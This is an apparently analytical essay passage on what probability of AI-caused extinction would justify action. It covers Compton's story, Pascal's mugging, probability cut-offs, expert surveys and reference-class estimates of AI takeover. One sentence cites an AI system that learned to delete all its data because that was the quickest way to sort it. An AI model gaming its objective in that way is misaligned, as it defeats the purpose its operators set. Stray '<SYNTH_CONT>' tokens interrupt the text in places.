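According to a well-known story, a physicist set a limit of this kind for the end of the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and described the interview in a 1959 magazine article. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

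There are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events 17 years earlier. Compton gave a different standard in his 1956 memoir, where he wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that there had never been a probability of three in a million, because ignition was impossible.

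The surviving calculation doesn't support Buck's account either. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction should die out. This gives a safety margin, but to turn it into a probability, someone would have had to judge how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

The story is still influential, and the physicist Max Tegmark has borrowed Compton's name for his "Compton constant", an estimated chance of losing control of advanced AI. If Compton did use the limit, he was being very cautious. A three in a million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive is about 7,000 expected deaths, and the war was killing several times that number every day on average. By that count, a bomb that ended the war a day sooner would have been worth a larger risk. Compton might also have cared about future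 generations, or just wanted a number that sounded tiny.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a far higher limit for himself. In a 2023 blog post, written while working on AI safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the largest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

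A 2% risk is more than 6,000 times the limit of three in a million in Buck's story. Among eight billion people, it means 160 million expected deaths. Under the doctors' treatment rule, a gamble with a 98% chance of a benefit and a 2% chance of a loss breaks even when the benefit is 1/49 of the loss, so Aaronson would have to value the answers at least that much. With a limit of three in a million, the benefit would only need to be about 1/333,000 of the loss.

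It is hard to believe that answers to great questions are worth thousands of times more than getting the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany, so at least one of these limits probably doesn't come from carefully weighing the benefit against the loss from extinction. Aaronson's idea is still useful, because anyone who applies it has to say what they expect to gain.

A developer who accepts a 2% risk of extinction accepts it for everyone. Governments often set stricter limits on risks imposed on others than on risks people choose for themselves. American rules for space launches, as Zamalloa-Chion lists them, allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch for the most endangered worker, but only 1 in a million for the most endangered member of the public. The workers chose the job and earn a living from it. By the same reasoning, the limit for AI should depend on what the people exposed to the risk would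 accept, which a government can't learn from one researcher's Faust parameter.

### How far the comparison holds

Many official limits rest on records that don't exist for AI. Aviation regulators, for example, started from accident statistics. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible system failures that could cause such an accident, so they divided that rate by 100 and set a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each failure. They can also check afterwards whether aircraft meet the standard.

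The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also based its limits on ordinary risks, deciding that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to people's existing risk of accidental death or cancer. Analysts used American figures from the 1980s to convert this into a limit on reactor core damage, and according to Zamalloa-Chion nobody has updated the calculation since.

But regulators will accept an estimate without a record of the disaster itself. Hardly any commercial reactor cores had melted when the industry adopted its estimate of 1 in 17,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* reached that figure by working out how pumps, valves and operators might fail together, using failure records for many of the parts. Nobody has comparable records for the steps by which AI might escape human control, so a figure for AI depends much more on judgment.

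The asteroid estimate was even better founded. Three centers calculated the probability separately, and at the peak ESA's figure was 2.8% and NASA's was 3.1%. Astronomers also knew how long they could keep observing and roughly how much they would learn. People who want to wait for better evidence about AI can't say when it will come or whether it will settle anything. This weakens the case for waiting as well as the case for relying on today's estimates of the danger.

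Differences in benefit are harder to allow for. Even if AI counted as an essential technology, Okrent and Whipple's most favored group, their limit would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Ord's estimate for AI, 1 in 950 per year, is about ten times higher. A supporter of AI might reply that this limit is too strict for a technology that could prevent so many deaths. Ord's estimate means about 8 million expected deaths a year, roughly an eighth of current deaths worldwide. If AI prevented more deaths than that, people alive today would on average be safer with it. Like the case against a pause, this reply depends on a forecast of medical progress and leaves out future generations. It also holds only if nobody could get the same cures from safer systems or by waiting a few years.

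Societies also treat familiar hazards very inconsistently. In 1995 a team led by Tammy Tengs compared the costs of 500 life-saving measures in the United States. The typical medical measure cost $19,000 for each year of life it saved, while the typical control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million, nearly 150 times as much. Officials trying to save the most years of life would have moved money from controlling toxic substances to medicine.

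An argument from consistency is therefore weaker when it relies on a single limit, since critics can reply that the limit is too strict and relax the rules for reactors instead of tightening those for AI. They would have to relax them a long way, though. A reactor limit ten times looser would allow core damage once in 1,000 years of operation, which is close to Ord's estimate for AI, and core damage does not always kill people, as Three Mile Island showed in 1979.

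## How small a probability can justify a response

Regulators chose limits such as one in a billion per flight hour for plane crashes, which are a far smaller loss than the end of humanity. Under the break-even rule, p > C/(fL), making the loss L ten times larger makes the threshold probability ten times smaller, if the measure's cost C and the fraction f of the risk that it removes stay the same.

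The mild measure in the earlier examples cost $10 billion and removed 20% of the risk. The table shows the probability needed to justify it for increasingly large disasters, with each life valued at $7 million.

| Loss from the disaster | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 in 200 |
| 8 billion lives | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| A trillion lives, most of them in the future | About 1 in 140 million |
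| A million trillion trillion lives | About 1 in 140 trillion trillion |

Some longtermists think the future could contain as many people as the last row assumes, or more. At that row's threshold, almost any story about how humanity might lose its future is probable enough to act on. The rule sets no minimum probability, so anyone who can describe a larger loss can lower the threshold further.

### Pascal's mugging

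In *Pascal's mugging*, a tiny chance of a vast payoff outweighs everything else a person cares about. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Petra Kosonen, 2022) retells Bostrom's version, in which a stranger asks a passer-by for a little money and promises to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If she values the money as much as one happy day, she should pay unless she thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is below one in a thousand quadrillion. If she thinks the chance is lower than that, he can promise more days.

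Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the reward in heaven would be infinite. The mugger's argument works even if the reward is finite, as long as it is very large.

People often defend expected value by saying that gains and losses average out over many choices, as they do for an insurance company. Kosonen invents a case in which this defense fails. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity. Tails means excruciating pain for everyone on Earth until the next toss, and heads means an unimaginable number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly land tails on all 20 million tosses over a billion years. But the prize is big enough to make the expected value positive, so Pascal, who chooses for humanity on that basis, accepts every time. Someone who always refused would almost certainly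 do better, even in the long run. Losses from extinction can't average out either, because it can happen only once.

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat a promise ten times as large as at least ten times less likely to be true, so that he gains nothing by raising it. This is reasonable when a stranger claims magic powers, but expected value theory doesn't require it, and someone who applies it to every large danger will dismiss the real ones too.

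Another way is to put a ceiling on value, so that L can't grow forever and the threshold stops falling. Kosonen shows that anyone who does this and also thinks the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare will sometimes have to choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

Pascal's mugging is no reason to ignore every small probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, points out that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. Its example is airline pilots, who train for emergencies that most of them will never face. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, but people admire the pilots' diligence and don't think they have been tricked into it. A 1% chance of extinction is ten thousand times larger than a one-in-a-million chance.

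### Whether 1% credence is enough

Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that people can have good reason to act on a theory they think is almost certainly wrong, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes establishes high stakes in expectation. The forum commenter who compared humans with other mammals put the risk of extinction at one in ten million per decade. Suppose the commenter is 99% sure that the comparison is sound, but thinks the risk is 10% if it isn't. They should then put the overall risk at about 0.1%, which is ten thousand times their original estimate.

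Chappell was partly answering the philosopher David Thorstad, who had questioned how much good it does to prevent extinction if the risk is high. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. Preventing extinction this century would then give humanity only four more centuries on average. The gain is enormous only if the risk will soon become very low and stay low, which philosophers call the *time of perils* hypothesis. Thorstad thought this hypothesis was probably false.

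Chappell replied that a hypothesis being "probably false" isn't enough reason to dismiss it. Suppose the risk will fall to 1 in 100,000 per century if the hypothesis is true, so that humanity survives for another 100,000 centuries on average. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance of being true, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should expect to gain about 1,004 centuries. About 1,000 of those come from the 1% chance that the hypothesis is true.

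Chappell allows an exception when an equally weighty possibility points the other way and cancels out the first. He also accepts that some claims deserve vanishingly low credence, and dismisses Pascal's muggers for that reason.

In December 2025, Thorstad called this style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objected that its users give a claim enough probability to matter without offering substantial new evidence for it. Anyone can do the same for a rival claim. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, that somebody will tie up everyone in the future and make them listen to endless Christmas carols. This would be terrible, but nobody gives it 1% credence. Countless detailed claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities.

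He thinks the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims. The risk has to be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and stay low for perhaps a million years. He doubts that this combination obviously deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. Using the gambit repeatedly also sharply lowers the probability that all the claims are true. If an argument needs three independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

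Chappell and Thorstad can agree on the arithmetic. With a credence of 1 in 100,000, the time of perils hypothesis adds only one century to the other four, and with 1 in a quadrillion it adds practically nothing. They disagree about whether the hypothesis deserves enough credence to matter, and about who has to show this. Thorstad thinks a strong claim about the far future starts with a trivial probability, and its supporters need evidence to justify a higher one. Chappell thinks neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. He also complained that Thorstad had misread him, saying that he was explaining a mistake in reasoning and used 1% only as an illustration.

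Chappell is right that showing a hypothesis is unlikely doesn't show that it is unlikely enough to ignore. But an illustration can't justify a credence of 1%. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell suggests 0.1% to 5% as a reasonable range for the risk of an existential catastrophe this century and leans towards 1%, but admits that these are "basically made-up numbers".

One commenter defended the time of perils by noting that people will always want to avoid extinction and may keep working to make it less likely, while nobody has a lasting motive to bring about the carols. Another, replying to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argued that the risk doesn't have to collapse. Surviving many centuries is evidence that the risk per century is low, so the risk could reasonably fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, which would make the expected length of the future infinite.

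That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the total grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on. Preventing extinction this century then gains about 95 centuries on average, even if we count the next billion centuries. That is 24 times the gain under a constant risk, but it is astronomical only if the population also grows enormously.

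Someone who counts only people alive today doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis, but Thorstad's demand still applies to the probability of the disaster itself. To justify a 1% credence in extinction from AI, a person needs reasons to think AI could cause it, beyond the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

A *de minimis risk* is one that people consider too improbable to need attention. If everyone treated probabilities below some cut-off as zero, the mugger would get nothing, however much he promised. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends such a rule and, according to a forum *Summary* of a paper by Kosonen, considers the right cut-off "subjective within reason". His own is 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 and the Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Buffon's cut-off is 200 billion times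 as high as Monton's.

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people divide it up. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) describes a study in which researchers told people their chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4 million per trip. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, or two a day for 55 years, that risk adds up to 1%. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives about the same figure for the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, and suggests making a general commitment to wearing a seat belt instead of deciding on each drive.

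An analyst could divide a 1% risk of extinction into 100,000 scenarios, each with a chance of one in ten million. A government that assessed each scenario separately and ignored any below one in a million would ignore the whole 1%. If the analyst had described the same danger as a single risk, the government would have to act.

A risk can also be tiny for each person but large for a population. As Sunstein notes, a person might sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but a regulator should pay attention to it if 200 million people face it. The regulator should expect 400 of them to be harmed. Kosonen makes the general point in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different result from ignoring them for the population.

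One version of the rule avoids the problem with scenarios by ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small slice of probability at each end. A slice of one in a million removes only a ten-thousandth of a 1% extinction risk, however many scenarios that risk contains. According to the *Summary*, Kosonen thinks this version would not ignore extinction. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) concludes that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

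Cut-offs have other problems. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people who treat a possibility as having zero probability won't bet on it, however good the odds. Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities may accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss. She concludes in her thesis that no theory can satisfy every principle of rationality that seems compelling.

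A cut-off also tempts people to adjust their estimates. If a published cut-off decides which risks a government must deal with, experts who want to avoid a subject can give a figure below it. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled trying to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi called remote. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi would have said 1%, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen this reply.

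### The chance of making a difference

A high p(doom) doesn't rule out AI safety being a Pascal's mugging, though some people argue that it does. Thornley (2026) gives a counterexample in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

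The break-even rule already includes this distinction. The chance that a measure averts the disaster is fp, where p is the probability of the disaster and f is the fraction of that risk the measure removes. If f is close to zero, so is fp, even when p is high.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI disaster is high enough to justify a response. He reasons that anyone reading his post is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because people concerned about other issues are just as close to presidents and rarely change what presidents do. He gives no figure, saying only that the chance is far better than the stranger's "1 in a bajillion".

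A commenter replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society should do, not what one person should. Thornley agreed that governments could plausibly avert the disaster if it is likely. The distinction is therefore more of a problem for Nanda's use of the threshold argument to discuss career choice than for arguments about national policy.

Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety would together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each would lower it by an average of one in a million, saving an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. If they all ignored effects smaller than 1 in 100,000, nobody would do the work and the risk would stay one point higher. This reasoning doesn't apply to the mugger's victims, because if he is lying, handing over a million wallets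 achieves no more than handing over one. It also doesn't apply to AI safety if the whole field is pursuing an approach that can't work.

According to the *Summary*, Kosonen thinks $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly lower extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That reduction is large enough to count under Condorcet's cut-off but not under Buffon's. If $10 billion achieved ten times as much, it would reach Buffon's cut-off too. A government using Buffon's cut-off might therefore fund the work as a single $10 billion budget but reject it if it were split into ten separate budgets of $1 billion.

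People can also make a disaster more likely. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a forum discussion of Thornley's post, a commenter wrote that most people in AI safety think some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that such increases should count. If a project has a one in a million chance of averting extinction and a 0.8 in a million chance of causing it, the project lowers the probability of extinction by only one in five million overall.

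### Probability neglect

Sunstein argues that people's alarm often doesn't depend on how probable a danger is, although thresholds based on common sense assume it does. He uses the term *probability neglect* for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to its likelihood, especially when emotions are strong.

To test this, he asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. He randomly divided them into four groups. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the question either mentioned only cancer or described it as gruesome and intensely painful. The students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". The table shows the average answers.

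| Cancer risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

By the standard theory, removing a risk ten times as large should be worth at least ten times as much. The average amount students would pay rose by only 173% with the plain description and 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein expected a smaller increase with the vivid description if emotion makes people neglect probability, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and each group had only about twenty students. The finding that students would pay only roughly twice as much to remove the larger risk is firmer, though the $800 limit may have reduced the measured difference.

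At the government's value of $11.8 million per life, removing the smaller of these risks would be worth about $12 and removing the larger about $118. Every group of students offered more than that, about 6 to 11 times as much for the smaller risk but at most about twice as much for the larger one.

A study of electric shocks by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Sunstein also describes, shows the role of emotion more clearly. Participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a bad outcome and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For a $20 loss, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For a short, painful but harmless shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

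The common-sense policy test begins with reactions such as refusing to board a plane that has a 5% chance of crashing. If people picture the crash and ignore the number, they might also refuse at 0.005%, so their refusal at 5% is weak evidence of where the threshold should be. Probability neglect can also make premise 3 seem true when it is false. People who feel the same alarm at 1% and 50% will think a better estimate is unnecessary, even if it would show that a burdensome measure isn't worth taking.

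Intuition can just as easily cause too little concern. In one insurance study Sunstein describes, people treated risks below a certain probability as zero and paid almost nothing to insure against them, but paid far more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it. This shows that people have a freak-out threshold, but not what the right threshold is. People may treat even a substantial risk from AI as zero if they can't picture how it would kill everyone, and may be alarmed by a tiny one if they have just watched a film about killer robots.

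Sunstein finds that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by neglecting it. Anyone using the common-sense policy test can therefore ask about several probabilities together and say what caution would mean giving up. For example, would a passenger give up a trip to see a dying parent if the plane had a 5% chance of crashing, or 0.1%, or one in a million? A passenger who would stay home in all three cases is reacting to the thought of a crash rather than to its probability, so the answer gives no reason to set the threshold at 5%.

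## Whether a rough estimate can be trusted

A passenger who would refuse to fly at a 5% chance of a crash still needs a reason to believe the engineers' figure. Premise 2 of the threshold argument is easier to defend than a precise estimate because it requires only that the risk is above a rough threshold. But if an estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the true risk may be far below that threshold.

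In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Defenders of the threshold argument see no conflict between these remarks, but critics think the second makes the first useless for policy.

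### Past cases, theory and judgment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the critics' case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. In their view, governments should likewise ask for the evidence behind AI risk forecasts before restricting what anyone may do. They argue that people who would lose from a ban on openly released AI models deserve an explanation, which a forecaster's guess doesn't provide. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them for their own decisions.

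The most common way to justify a probability is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

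A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. Researchers have no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some have guessed how much computing power human-level AI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but that doesn't help predict whether people could control it.

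A reader who commented on the essay raised the further difficulty that it is hard to say what "doing nothing" about the risk from AI would mean. Astronomers can calculate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that do as they ask. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by comparing the risk under two specific policies.

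The remaining option is to trust expert judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on subjects such as geopolitics, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the same sort of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. They conclude that the forecasts mostly reflect how worried each group is.

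### Whether a track record helps

A good track record might justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that an ordinary track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster is better by one common scoring rule, and about a trillion by another.

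This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster faced only one-in-a-million events and said 1% every time. After 300 questions, almost certainly none of the events would have happened. If 1% were correct, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%, so a few hundred suitable questions could reveal the exaggeration. But no such test could include extinction, so the doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to it remains.

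Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. A common one gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so someone unsure between a low figure and a high one has a reason to lean towards the high one.

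The point about scoring is weaker than the others. Under these rules a forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities she considers possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, far above the figure she thinks most likely. But 2.1% is also the right figure for calculating the expected loss, so reporting it does not exaggerate the risk.

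### Unknowable does not mean low

A critic on LessWrong complained that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low, and that they treat "unknowable" as if it meant "very low". Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the critic asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that help if the risk is high.

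Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in another note. They leave out the reasons why the risk might be underestimated because, in their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. This is a coherent political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Someone can know that a measure makes a danger worse without knowing how large the danger is, but the claim about restrictions needs its own evidence.

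In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He thinks this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments have acted on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks, though he admits that the risks of AI are more uncertain.

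Tokson also thinks history is more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. AI already outperforms people at many narrow tasks, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. One AI system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all, because that was quickest. He would use such precedents to estimate the probability of each step towards extinction, then multiply the probabilities. The precedents are good evidence that events like these steps can happen, but much weaker evidence of how probable the whole sequence is.

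Investors also act on probabilities for events that can't repeat, even though no one can measure how often such events happen. A company's share price, for example, reflects traders' guesses about the chance that it will go bankrupt. But traders who guess badly lose money, and they can compare their guesses with what happened to thousands of other companies. People who give a p(doom) have neither check.

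Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related criticism in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Humanity's survival wouldn't disprove a 10% estimate, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to confirm it. A claim that the risk is negligible has almost the same problem, because evidence for it would build up only slowly as humanity survived.

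People can still investigate particular routes to disaster. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that designing a deadly virus is like building with Legos without instructions, and that an attempt would more likely fail than succeed. This is a good reason to lower an estimate that assumes such attempts are easy. But it doesn't show that the risk is below 1%, since an attempt with a 20% chance of success would probably fail too.

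### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander had a similar argument in 2023. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction from AI as a distant possibility, like every other specific future people might imagine. He also distrusted long arguments for doom. He thought people who keep arguing about doom grow more pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together.

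Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He considered three readings of Cowen's argument and tested them on an imaginary case in which a 100-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things almost never kill all of humanity, so people need a strong argument before they believe that a particular thing will. Alexander answered that there is no track record for starships or for AI smarter than people. Someone can argue that the risk is near 0% because a hundred major inventions since agriculture failed to end humanity, or that it is near 100% because more intelligent species have replaced and wiped out their human-like ancestors about a dozen times.

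Cowen might instead have meant that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. The aliens, for example, could be scientists, missionaries or long dead. By that reasoning, anyone could halve the estimated risk by thinking of another hundred harmless stories. Finally, he might have meant that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

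Alexander makes a similar mistake himself when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. AI could kill everyone, AI could take control but leave people alive, or people could stay in control. Someone totally uncertain about these three outcomes can't give each of them 50%, because the total would be 150%. As with the aliens, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a high estimate any more than a low one.

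Alexander's three readings also leave out Cowen's best argument. Cowen imagined readers asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground, because a long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that AI at least offers great benefits, including help against other existential risks. He thought international cooperation was impossible and saw no case for waiting while China caught up. If he is right, a pause would sacrifice too much and achieve too little, so the probability of disaster needed to justify one is higher, but disaster is no less likely. Cowen supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records that he and Alexander exchanged further replies, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood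 him.

### How far the estimates spread

Premise 2 would be safe if all well-informed people put the risk above the relevant threshold. For many thresholds they don't.

A 2023 survey used several wordings to ask 2,778 AI researchers about human extinction. One asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high figures. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

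Tokson relies on a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least that chance, depending on the wording, so "about half" would be safer than "most". Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Only 17% of the researchers contacted for the 2022 edition replied.

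Estimates depend heavily on who answers. The paper on the public event reports that the audience at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event started, though these people had chosen to attend and the question was worded slightly differently. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25%, but their estimates covered disasters from any cause.

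| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| People attending the 2026 summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | About 50% |

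Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, at 99.9%.

Some newer surveys cover smaller disasters. Between May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Superforecasters therefore don't dismiss every danger from AI, even though their 2022 median for extinction was about an eighth of the experts'. But many plane crashes kill more than 50 people, so these figures are of little help in estimating the risk of extinction.

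*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security experts in another survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The survey covered 111 experts (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). In a different survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). These answers bear more directly on whether to act than a p(doom) does. They show that many informed people accept something like premises 1 and 2 together, but not that their estimates are right.

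### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected many of the reference classes that Narayanan and Kapoor consider uninformative, to see what figures those classes would give. The table shows some of his results for a fifty-year period. The averages give less weight to comparisons he found less convincing.

| Past cases | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
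| Species that died out because a more intelligent one arose | 6.7% | 67% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening, as a guide to human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Serious incidents with existing AI, as a guide to one that kills everyone | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and supernovas | 0.005% | 0.06% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple count would give a risk of zero. Freitas-Groff instead uses a standard formula that starts from an assumption about the risk and adjusts it for the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimate for the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). If n is 81, this gives 0.61%, the lowest figure in his range for inventions. Another standard starting assumption gives 1/(n + 2), or 1.2%, which is about twice as high for the same record.

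He combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He calls the exercise rough and full of subjective choices, but it still helps show what an estimate depends on. A person can get a high figure from these classes only by relying heavily on what humans did to other animals, and will get a lower one if they think AI is more like earlier inventions.

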